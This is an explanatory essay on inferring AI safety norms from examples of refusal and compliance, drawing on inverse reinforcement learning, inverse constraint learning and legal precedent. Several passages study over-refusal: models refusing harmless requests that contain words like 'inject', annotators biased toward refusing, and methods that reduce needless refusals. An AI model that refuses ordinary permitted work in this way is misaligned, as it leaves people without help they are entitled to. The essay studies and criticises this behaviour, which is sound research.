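# Inferring General Safety Norms from Examples of Refusal and Compliance

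## What does it mean to infer a norm from refusals and compliances?

A safety norm is a general standard for which requests an AI system should decline, including requests nobody has made yet. Developers write some of these norms down, but they also teach them by example. For each example, someone decides whether the assistant should refuse a particular request or comply with it, meaning do what it asks. The developer then trains the assistant on many of these recorded decisions. Inferring a norm from refusals and compliances means using these examples to arrive at a standard that also covers requests not among them.

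Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and legal theory both study this step. IRL, a branch of machine learning, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The reward function is a numerical score that the person being observed seems to be trying to maximize. Legal theory studies how courts use the decision in one dispute to work out the law for the next. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that judging has the same structure as AI alignment, the work of getting models to act on human values. Training data guides a model roughly as past decisions guide a judge, and in both settings several rules may fit the existing examples equally well.

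### Training on judged requests

A language model first learns to predict text in general. Developers then fine-tune it, which means that they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning each item pairs a request x with the reply y that the developer wants, and the reply is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ. Training adjusts the model to lower this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

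−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the target reply, given the request and the tokens before it. The formula contains no term for harm, so a refusal is just another reply to imitate. IRL researchers would call a request paired with the refusal or answer it received a demonstration, meaning a recorded decision by someone whose judgment the learner should follow.

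Models generalize surprisingly well from refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual training mixture, which combines ordinary requests and helpful replies with some toxic requests and refusals. It cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the data and the trained model replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. It is harder to tell what models generalize to, because the examples contain so little information. In the training data of *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), the reply to every harmful request is picked at random from 20 stock refusals, such as "I can't assist with that." Uniform replies made sense because the experiment compared ways of choosing prompts, but they don't give a model trained on them any information about why refusing was right.

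More data can help. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) replaced a smaller data set, which had generalized poorly in early trials, with one of 330,000 request-and-reply pairs that human annotators had labelled across 14 safety categories. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) connects over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, to features of the harmful training requests that the model has come to associate with refusing. These features include words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which look alarming in a safety data set. A rule like "refuse when the request contains *inject*" may fit many of the recorded refusals, but the same words are common in SQL, a language for querying databases. Adding 248 harmless requests built around the same triggers balanced safety and usefulness better than adding some 22,000 generic harmless ones, which suggests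 that the contrasts between examples matter more than their number.

A model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations that its training did not include. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one reason why the company's models fall short of its model specification, the written account of how they should behave.

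### An assistant asked about other people

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose an assistant receives requests for information about people, and four facts about a request, which legal theorists call factors, bear on the decision. Two count for refusal: P (a private home address is wanted) and H (the asker is hostile to the person). Two count for compliance: L (the information is publicly listed) and A (the asker must serve court papers). The assistant has three decisions to learn from and two open requests to decide. One open request has a further feature, T: the asker wants someone's daily movements, pieced together from public posts.

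| | Request | Factors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | A hostile asker wants a publicly listed home address | {P,H,L} | Refused |
| Decision 2 | Someone wants publicly listed information | {L} | Answered |
| Decision 3 | Someone who must serve court papers wants a home address | {P,A} | Answered |
| Open | Someone wants a publicly listed home address | {P,L} | ? |
| Open | Someone wants a person's daily movements, pieced together from public posts | {T,L} | ? |

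Real specifications contain decisions much like these. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the assistant gives out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but declines to give her personal one. It also lists estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, but withholds the home addresses of a company's staff.

Four factors can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and a norm assigns each combination a refusal or an answer, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible norms. The three decisions fix three of the 16 combinations, which leaves 8,192 norms, and exactly half of those require refusing {P,L}. Most of the 8,192 are implausible. Suppose then that adding a factor for refusal never turns a refusal into an answer, and that adding a factor for compliance never turns an answer into a refusal. Of the 64 norms that remain, 25 require refusing {P,L} and 39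 require answering it. This majority is not evidence about which rule the decision-maker had in mind, because it only counts the possible rules. To infer more, the learner needs a prior, which is an assumption about which rules are likely before it sees any examples.

Actual models show the same dependence. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on the same set of stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The experiment concerned cheese rather than home addresses and did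 not involve refusals, but it is a clear case of identical demonstrations leading to different norms.

A norm can be written as a reward function with a weight for each factor, where the assistant refuses whenever the factors for refusal have a greater total weight than the factors for compliance. The weights P = 3, H = 1, L = 2 and A = 5 reproduce all three decisions, and they still do if the weights of P and H are swapped. But the assistant refuses {P,L} if P weighs 3 and answers it if P weighs 1. Rewards of this kind are therefore not identifiable from the three decisions, meaning that more than one set of weights fits them.

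A norm can also take the form of a constraint, a limit that behaviour must respect whatever the task. Decision 1 may express a constraint against ever giving a hostile asker someone's home address. If so, the assistant should refuse even when the asker also has court papers to serve. Under either set of weights, though, it hands over the address, because {P,H,A} comes to 4 for refusal and 5 for compliance. None of the three decisions tests this case.

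Part of the trouble is that decision 1 is too easy. P and H both support refusal, and either might have been enough. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the examples OpenAI added to its specification in October 2026 have "overdetermined" answers, and so don't teach a model what to do in the hard cases.

### What a court records besides the outcome

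A precedent is an earlier court decision on a point of law that later courts must take into account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a typical common-law judgment has five parts: the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling on the issue, and the result for the parties. A request paired with a stock refusal contains only the facts and the result.

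The missing parts determine how widely a decision applies. In a judgment, the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, is the ruling on which the result rests, and it binds later courts. Other remarks are *obiter dicta* (singular *obiter dictum*) and do not bind them. If the person who made decision 1 had added the note "Refuse, because this would tell a hostile person where someone lives. Workplace addresses may deserve some care too", the first sentence would give the ratio and the remark about workplaces would be an obiter dictum. If the note had instead said "Refuse, because home addresses are private even when listed", the outcome would have been the same, but the ratio would also have covered {P,L}.

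Courts seldom label the ratio, the rule on which a decision rests, and legal theorists disagree about how to find it. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer was liable. The ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and something that can injure people if its maker is careless. Each of these descriptions is true, but each gives a rule that covers a different range of products.

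A later court can also decline to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a relevant way, which lawyers call distinguishing. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), an evaluation of language models on legal reasoning, describes two such differences. The new case may lack a factor that helped the winner of the earlier case, or it may have an added factor that favours the side that lost. {P,L} differs from all three decisions in one of these ways, so whoever decides it can find a reason to set each of them aside. It lacks the hostility of decision 1 and the court papers of decision 3, and it includes a home address, which decision 2 did not.

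Analogy works in the opposite direction. A court uses an earlier decision to support its ruling in a case that resembles the earlier one but falls outside its ratio. Analogies vary in strength and do not bind the court. They also depend on the question at issue. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, knives are like guns if the issue is weapons, but like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. Similarly, whether a record of someone's daily movements is like a home address depends on the objection to giving out the address. If the objection is that a stranger could find the person, the resemblance is close. If it is that homes are private places, a timeline built from posts the person chose to publish looks rather different.

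### New combinations and new features

People who work on machine learning would say that the assistant has to generalize to handle both open requests, but it lacks something different in each.

For {P,L}, the learner has seen both considerations in decided requests and has learned that a home address (P) counts for refusal and public listing (L) counts for compliance. But it has never seen a decision in which only P and L were present, so it can't yet rank one above the other. One well-chosen further decision would settle the ranking.

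Given {T,L}, the learner does not know whether T counts for or against answering, or whether it matters at all. Adding T doubles the possible combinations from 16 to 32, and the three decisions cover none of the 16 new ones. If the learner ignores T, the request looks the same as decision 2, so the learner answers. If it treats anything unfamiliar as a reason to refuse, it may refuse this request along with many harmless ones. If giving out the timeline would do harm, this is an unseen harm, meaning one with a relevant feature that appears in none of the examples. Any harm from answering {P,L} would not be unseen, because both of its features appear in the examples.

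*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives an example of how a precedent constrains later decisions. A court has held that an airline may refuse to carry a passenger's pet crocodile because the risk to safety or hygiene outweighed the fact that the animal was on a leash or in a cage. Now a passenger wants to bring a dog that poses the same kind of risk and is likewise restrained, but is also an assistance animal. The later court may not rule for the passenger on the ground that the dog is restrained, since the earlier court ranked that reason below the risk. It may rule for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, a factor absent from the crocodile case, or it may rule for the airline. A precedent that permits either decision is of limited help to an assistant that has to produce some reply. The example also assumes that being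 an assistance animal counts in the passenger's favour, and nobody has settled the equivalent question for T.

The two problems are not entirely distinct. If the learner describes P more broadly, as information that shows where to find a person, T may be an instance of P, much as the ginger beer was also an article for human use. {T,L} would then be a combination of known features. So choosing the features is part of the inference, and the decisions don't determine that choice.

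A written rule still has to be interpreted. OpenAI's October 2025 text instructed the assistant not to give out private information about people, even if it is available somewhere online. That settles {P,L} in favour of refusal, provided that a listed home address counts as private. The answer for {T,L} depends on whether a pattern assembled from public posts is private information, and the text's only guidance was that this depends in part on context. OpenAI has since replaced that version. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address.

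### Matching the two vocabularies

OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution that needs rulings to fill it out, and some researchers have proposed aligning AI systems directly through case law. If these comparisons are sound, the parts of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) should have counterparts in the theory of precedent. The obvious candidates are listed below.

| Inverse reinforcement learning | Precedent | In the example |
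|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Decided case | {P,A}, answered |
| Feature | Factor | A: the asker must serve court papers |
| Reward weight | Ranking of reasons | A outweighs P |

The pairing is a hypothesis, and it could fail in more than one way. A full set of weights gives an answer for every combination of known factors, but decision 3 supports only the ranking of A above P, which doesn't settle whether A also outweighs P and H together. The authority of the examples may be a deeper difference. A common-law court must sometimes follow a precedent it believes is wrong, because the precedent helps make the law what it is. A demonstration in IRL is only evidence of what somebody wanted, so a learner with enough contrary evidence can treat it as a mistake.

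## What can inverse reinforcement learning recover from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour. A recovered reward would be useful for safety norms because it scores every request the learner can describe, including ones nobody has decided. But several rewards can fit the same behaviour and still disagree about those undecided requests, as the three decisions about personal information showed.

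### From behaviour to a reward

IRL researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of states s, actions a, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward r(s, a) scores each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the state could be the conversation so far and the action its next reply. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and its value is the expected total

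r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

An optimal policy makes this total as large as possible from every starting state.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formally stated the inverse problem in 2000. Their learner observes a policy and assumes it is optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the observed policy from then on. A reward fits if, in every state, the Q of the demonstrator's action is at least as high as that of any other action. Many rewards fit, always including a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell acknowledged this ambiguity and worked out its extent for rewards that depend only on the state.

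Later methods differ in how they choose among the rewards that fit. Max-margin methods prefer a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a clear margin. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. If θ stands for the numbers that define a reward and D for the demonstrations, then

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ)

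Here p(θ) is the prior. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a demonstrator with reward θ would have produced these demonstrations, and p(θ | D), the updated probability of θ, is the posterior. The likelihood has to leave room for mistakes, since otherwise a single slip by the demonstrator would rule out the true reward. The usual choice is the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

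The sum runs over all available actions a′. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks an action at random, and as β grows the demonstrator becomes almost certain to pick the best one.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, derives a similar formula in a different way. The learner measures the average features of the demonstrations, such as how often a driver brakes or changes lane. Many probability distributions over behaviour match those averages, so the learner chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond them. The probability of a whole course of behaviour is then proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists its feature totals and θ their weights. For a single decision with no later consequences, this is the Boltzmann rule.

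### Refusing or answering as one choice

Most of this machinery falls away when an assistant receives a single request, refuses or answers it, and is done. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat language models in this way, on the ground that long-term dynamics seldom matter for a single reply. What remains is a comparison of two options. Let refusing be worth 0, and let answering be worth

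v = b + (the sum of the weights of the factors present)

where b is the value of answering a request with none of the listed factors. Putting these two values into the Boltzmann rule gives the chance of answering:

exp(βv) / (exp(βv) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βv))

The assistant will probably answer if v is positive and refuse if v is negative. Factors that favor refusal, such as a private home address (P) or a hostile asker (H), would normally have negative weights. Public listing (L) and the need to serve court papers (A) would normally have positive weights, or at worst zero.

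Many weightings fit the three decisions, including these two. Weighting I has b = 1, P = −3, H = 0, L = 0 and A = 4, so the objection is entirely to the home address. Weighting II has b = 1, P = 0, H = −3, L = 0 and A = 1, so the objection is entirely to the hostility.

| Request | v under weighting I | v under weighting II | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| {P,H,L} | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 3 = −2 | Refused |
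| {L} | 1 | 1 | Answered |
| {P,A} | 1 − 3 + 4 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Answered |
| {P,L} | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 | Undecided |
| {P,H,A} | 1 − 3 + 4 = 2 | 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 | Undecided |

With β = 1, each weighting gives the three recorded outcomes a joint probability of about 0.57. Recording the same three kinds of request a thousand more times would not distinguish the weightings, because both predict the same frequency of refusal for each kind. Yet they lead to opposite decisions about whether to give a stranger a listed home address.

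A decision on {P,L} helps the learner distinguish the two weightings, and how much it helps depends on β, which is higher when the learner takes the demonstrator to be more reliable. If the learner starts with even odds and β = 1, a refusal raises the probability of weighting I to 77%, and an answer raises that of weighting II to 86%. With β = 3, a refusal raises the probability of weighting I to 95%.

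It doesn't settle everything, even if repeated decisions revealed the exact v of each decided combination. There are five unknown numbers (b and four weights), and the original decisions supply three equations, which leaves two degrees of freedom. {P,L} removes one. The other remains because raising b by 1 and lowering the weights of L and A by 1 each keeps all four decided values the same, but lowers the value of {P,L,A}, a listed home address wanted for serving court papers, by 1. A request with none of the four factors would remove this last freedom, since its value is b alone.

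Decisions on requests without the feature T, a person's movements pieced together from public posts, give no evidence about T's weight, however many the learner sees. In these requests the weight is multiplied by zero in v, so it never appears in the likelihood. Both weightings value {T,L} at 1 plus the weight of T. If the learner's prior for that weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 16% chance that refusing is right. With a standard deviation of 3, the chance is 37%. In both cases the average value of answering is still 1, so a learner that acts on the average answers as if T were absent.

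A different prior could link the weights, for instance by assuming that T is probably about as bad as P. Decisions about home addresses would then shift the estimate for T, but the demonstrations could not test the assumption that links them.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

In longer decision processes the ambiguity is greater. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing about which policy is best, and neither does multiplying every reward by a positive number. A third change, which researchers call reward shaping, moves reward between one moment and the next. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known result about demonstrators who maximize reward plus a bonus, of strength λ, for varying their actions. Every reward that fits such a demonstrator's policy has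 the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + g(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

The function g can be anything, so the learner has one free number for every state. For example, let γ = 0.9 and let g be −10 in one state and 0 elsewhere. Any action certain to lead into that state from another gains 9, and any action taken inside it loses an extra 10. Discounted to the moment of entry, these changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the demonstrator behaves exactly as before.

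This is harmless until the environment changes. If an action that used to lead into the state now leads somewhere else, an agent trained on the shaped reward still receives the 9 but never loses the 10. It may then behave quite differently from the demonstrator, even though the reward matched the demonstrations perfectly.

Watching demonstrators in more than one environment can help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues (2021) showed that two experts with the same reward but different transitions or discount factors sometimes determine that reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues found an equivalent condition that is easier to check. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, γ₁ and γ₂ are the two experts' discount factors, and T₁ and T₂ hold their transition probabilities for that action. They then stack the results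 for all actions. With |S| states, the combined matrix has 2|S| columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2|S| − 1, because the constant is then the only remaining ambiguity.

The condition can fail when the expert's actions don't affect some part of the state, such as the weather or, for a small investor, the stock market. No number of experts then identifies the full reward. The rank is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated transitions. Rolland and colleagues therefore also study a more modest aim, and give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts produces optimal behaviour in a third environment. Earlier, Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner that chooses the environments in which it watches the expert, and showed that it can recover the reward up to a constant.

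Much of this ambiguity disappears in the one-step case. With γ = 0, the formula above reduces to λ log π(a | s) + g(s), so the only free term is g(s), which is added equally to the rewards for refusing and answering. It cancels when the two are compared, and setting the reward for refusal to 0 removes it. A second expert with different transitions adds nothing here, since every block of the matrix becomes the identity, but there is also no shaping left to resolve. We still can't tell whether the demonstrator would rather receive one request than another, but this doesn't affect whether to refuse or answer either of them.

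The scale of the reward remains ambiguous. Doubling every weight and halving the precision β leaves every choice probability the same, so a demonstrator with strong preferences and low precision looks just like one with weak preferences and high precision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fixes the scale by making the sizes of its main preference weights add up to 1. The scale doesn't affect whether refusing or answering is better, but it matters when a developer adds the recovered reward to another score, such as one for helpfulness.

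The ambiguity between features remains entirely unresolved, and it is the one that affects safety norms most. A new combination of factors is the counterpart of a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward becomes easier to identify if the learner restricts it to a weighted sum of a few chosen features. This is also true of the running example. However, if the list of features omits T, the other weights are no harder to find, but the learner will always treat {T,L} as {L}.

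### When the demonstrator does not fit the model

So far we have assumed that the learner has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and Abate argue that in practice this behavioural model will always be somewhat wrong, because the relationship between what people want and what they do is complicated. They derive exact conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. A false reward that reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour is enough for imitation, but not for finding out what the demonstrator wanted.

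Suppose, for example, that managers blame annotators for harmful answers but never for needless refusals, so the annotators decide as if every answer were worth 1.5 less than it is. A learner that does not account for this will estimate b at −0.5 when the true value is 1. It will then tend to refuse {L}, a harmless request for listed information, just as the annotators do. More decisions from the same annotators only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong estimate. The learner imitates the annotators successfully, but using its estimate to judge which requests are harmful would lead to over-refusal.

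Errors about the available options can do similar damage. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a learner that is wrong about which options the demonstrator had sometimes makes catastrophic errors. Suppose that answering a request in full is worth 1 to an annotator and passing on a message without revealing the address is worth 2, so the annotator passes on the message. If the data set allows only "answered" and "refused", and a clerk files this under "refused", the learner concludes that answering is worse than refusing, even though the annotator thought it was better.

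A better behavioural model reduces these errors. Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that wrong ones can cause large mistakes in the reward, which shrink as the model improves. So it is tempting to have the learner infer the demonstrator's habits along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that this cannot work from behaviour alone, even if the learner prefers simple explanations. They treat an explanation as a pair: a reward, and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. Three degenerate pairs fit any behaviour whatever:

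- a perfect maximizer, with a reward for doing exactly what the person did
- a perfect minimizer, with the same reward multiplied by −1
- a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero

Each of these takes hardly more space to write down than the behaviour itself. The true pair also has to generate the behaviour, and it contains further information about what the person wants and where they go wrong. It is therefore unlikely to be simpler than the others, so a preference for simplicity gives the learner no reason to choose it.

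This problem also arises in single decisions. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−βv)) gives the same value if β and v both change sign. The person who refused {P,H,L} may have been protecting someone, or may have wanted the address to get out and reliably done the opposite of what they wanted. The second explanation is implausible, but the learner can rule it out only by assuming beforehand that people mostly act on their aims.

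Language models fit the Boltzmann rule better than people do, at least in one narrow setting. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that a model forced to choose by producing a single token follows the rule exactly. Its internal scores for the tokens serve as the values, and the experimenter sets β through the sampling temperature. But when they tested twelve models on choices between investments, moving an option within the menu or adding a third, plainly worse option could change an option's value. A reward that depends only on risk and return would therefore misdescribe the models, even though the choice rule was right.

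How well a fitted reward predicts a model's actions can also depend on whether the model reasons before acting. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze in which it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They fitted a one-step reward to its 3,194 decisions. The reward predicted 45.2% of held-out moves when the model had reasoned first and 29.2% when it had not, while guessing among the four directions would give 25%. The researchers recovered far more of the task's structure when they fitted the same kind of reward to optimal moves from a planning program. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from the model, which did not consistently act on a simple reward, rather than from the maze.

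### Recovering the rewards of trained language models

Researchers can't check a reward inferred from a person's behavior against the person's true reward, but they can do this with a language model if they first train it on a known reward. Most such experiments use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model, normally trained on human judgments, scores a language model's replies and further training raises the scores. The researchers then try to reconstruct the reward from the replies alone.

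Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their known reward was a classifier that penalized toxic text. They treated non-toxic replies from the trained model as demonstrations and toxic replies from the original model as the contrast, then used a max-margin method to fit a reward that was a weighted sum of the model's internal features. The recovered rewards classified held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. They also worked as training signals. On one benchmark, training the 70-million-parameter model with the recovered reward reduced its rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original reward.

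The same experiment illustrates the ambiguity. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training, and eight of the good versions classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some penalized toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded text that wasn't toxic. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. But some of the differences may only be shifts of scale that never affect a choice between two replies. When a difference does affect the choice, picking a version adds a preference that the demonstrations did not contain.

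Two follow-up projects from overlapping teams try to narrow the range. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on pairs of replies that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They add a second component to the reward, train it only on these failures, and demand a clearer separation there. The approach resembles asking for a decision on {P,L} instead of another copy of decision 1. They trained on 20,000 pairs per model, with models of up to 410 million parameters. The results for the maximum-entropy version on the largest model were mixed:

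| How the method finds failures | F1 (classification, higher is better) | AUC (ranking, higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no special treatment | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| By comparison with true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| By the reward's own uncertainty | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version that finds failures without labels is the best classifier, but the reward it recovers is further from the true reward than the standard method's. This matters because an auditor who knew the true labels would have less need of the method. Patel and colleagues also prove that extra constraints from failures shrink the set of rewards that fit, but a smaller set need not be nearer the truth. If some of the "failures" are close calls or labelling errors, the stricter constraints can exclude the right reward. Even so, retraining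 a model with the failure-aware reward reduced its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

Bou and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate a distribution over rewards. Their prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, and their likelihood is the formula for a single choice, with v replaced by the difference in reward between two replies. They split the data into five batches and use the posterior from each batch as the prior for the next. On a model with a billion parameters, the distribution became much narrower than after a single round of fitting, but accuracy on pairs was almost unchanged (75.2% against 76.0%). Narrowness is therefore weak evidence of correctness, especially since exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. Retraining gave a stronger result. With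 the reward from the first batch, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", whereas with rewards from later batches it gave fluent replies and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

In the work closest to refusals, *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to pick out an RLHF-trained model's reply from among replies by the original model. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and five known reward models. The network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true rewards. They then broke the recovered reward into simpler features and looked for those unusually active in known bad replies. For an overcautious model, they found 19 such features in three groups: stock refusals, hedging, and phrases that invoke safety. Penalizing these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still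 refused 91.2% of harmful ones, slightly more than before.

That repair is useful, but the features concern how a refusal sounds. They show that training had rewarded cautious wording, but reveal little about which facts in a request justify caution. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so someone must already know what kind of fault to look for.

All four projects rely on a contrast between a model before and after training. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use only demonstrations. They train a simple classifier to tell expert replies from the model's own, based on a small set of features, and use its score as a reward. This reward improved replies both when they used it to choose among several candidates and when they trained on it. It is a weighted sum of the features, so it is easy to inspect but cannot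 penalize a harm that none of them measure.

### How far a recovered reward carries over

High accuracy on held-out data is weak evidence of accuracy in new situations if the held-out data come from the same source as the training data. For example, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.

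Abels and colleagues measured such a gap. They gave three models of around 30 billion parameters a set of standard questionnaire-style choices and had them play three games about shared resources. From each task, they inferred how much the model cared about its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment, while allowing for short-sighted planning and random slips. Models without special instructions weighed the other player's payoff about as much as their own in the questionnaires but gave it almost no weight in the games. Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, because the difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan.

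Rewards inferred from one game helped predict choices in another, usually at least as well as assuming that the model perfectly followed its instructions. But there were large exceptions. For models told to care only about the environment, the inferred environmental weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. Abels and colleagues also caution that fitting preferences and errors together does not separate them uniquely, which is the same problem as with β and v, in a more complex setting.

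The closest test for harms is by Patel and colleagues, who trained a reward on one kind of toxic text and applied it to others. A reward learned from attacks on people's identity transferred well to obscene language, presumably because the two share vocabulary. Threats were the most distinct category. A threat can be worded politely, so a reward trained to detect abuse may have no feature that responds to it.

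A Bayesian learner can at least detect unfamiliar cases. In the running example, the weight of T keeps its full prior uncertainty, so the estimated value of {T,L} is also uncertain. Bou and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where uncertainty about a reply's reward rose with the reply's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Some of this is arithmetic, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features. In a harder test, the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts. Uncertainty about the reward still distinguished the affected replies from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while a toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. However, uncertainty can reveal an unfamiliar feature only if the description the learner uses includes that feature.

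## Can a prohibition be learned from what a demonstrator avoids?

Inverse constraint learning tries to recover constraints directly, such as a rule against ever giving a hostile person someone's home address. The learner already knows the reward for the task and infers the constraint from where a competent demonstrator accepts less reward than was available. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or doing the dishes. Its owner could easily forget to state this rule, because a human helper would take it for granted.

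### Better options that the demonstrator passed up

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) sets out the basic inference. Suppose a driver wants to arrive as soon as possible and takes a road that needs 12 minutes, although another would have taken 8. If nothing the learner knows about, such as the car's top speed, rules out the faster road, then some unknown constraint must rule it out. The driver also didn't take a 15-minute road, but this is no evidence of a prohibition, since the driver had no reason to choose a slower road.

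When a demonstrator passes up a better route, the learner can usually infer only that something on that route is prohibited. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and look for a labelling in which every cell on a demonstrated route is safe and every better route contains at least one unsafe cell. If other demonstrations have passed through four of a better route's five cells, the fifth must be unsafe. In other cases, several labellings may fit the demonstrations, so the method identifies only part of the prohibited region with certainty.

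The same reasoning applies to the three decisions about personal information. If answering any request scores 1 and refusing scores 0, the demonstrator gave up a point in decision 1 by refusing to give a hostile asker a listed home address ({P,H,L}), so some constraint must forbid that answer. If that constraint is a single rule of the form "never answer a request that has all of these factors", P, H and L can form seven such rules. The demonstrator answered a request with L in decision 2 and one with P in decision 3, which eliminates the rules against L alone and P alone. Of the five rules left, only the one against P and L together forbids the open request {P,L}. None of the five forbids {T,L}, the request for a person's daily movements.

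All this depends on knowing the task reward. If the learner has to infer the reward as well, many pairs of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour, as Jang, Song and Park (2023) note in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*. Their method explains as much of the behaviour as it can with a reward built from task features, which a person must choose, and treats the remainder as the constraint. They tested it on simulated robot tasks, such as carrying an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15°. In new scenarios, its success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that Safe RLHF, which learns a reward and a constraint from human preferences, similarly needs separate kinds of label for the two. For an assistant, somebody must therefore separate helpfulness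 from safety before the learner starts.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

Listing every better alternative is impractical when a robot has dozens of joint positions and acts a thousand times per run. Kim and colleagues instead alternate between two steps. They train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current guess at the constraint, then choose a new constraint that assigns high cost to what the trained policies do and low cost to what the expert does. If a policy finds a shortcut that earns more reward but that the expert never uses, the new constraint tends to keep the next policy from using it.

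Mathematically this is a game. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of f when an agent follows policy π, let π_E be the expert's policy, r the task reward and c the constraint's cost. The method looks for

max over c and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

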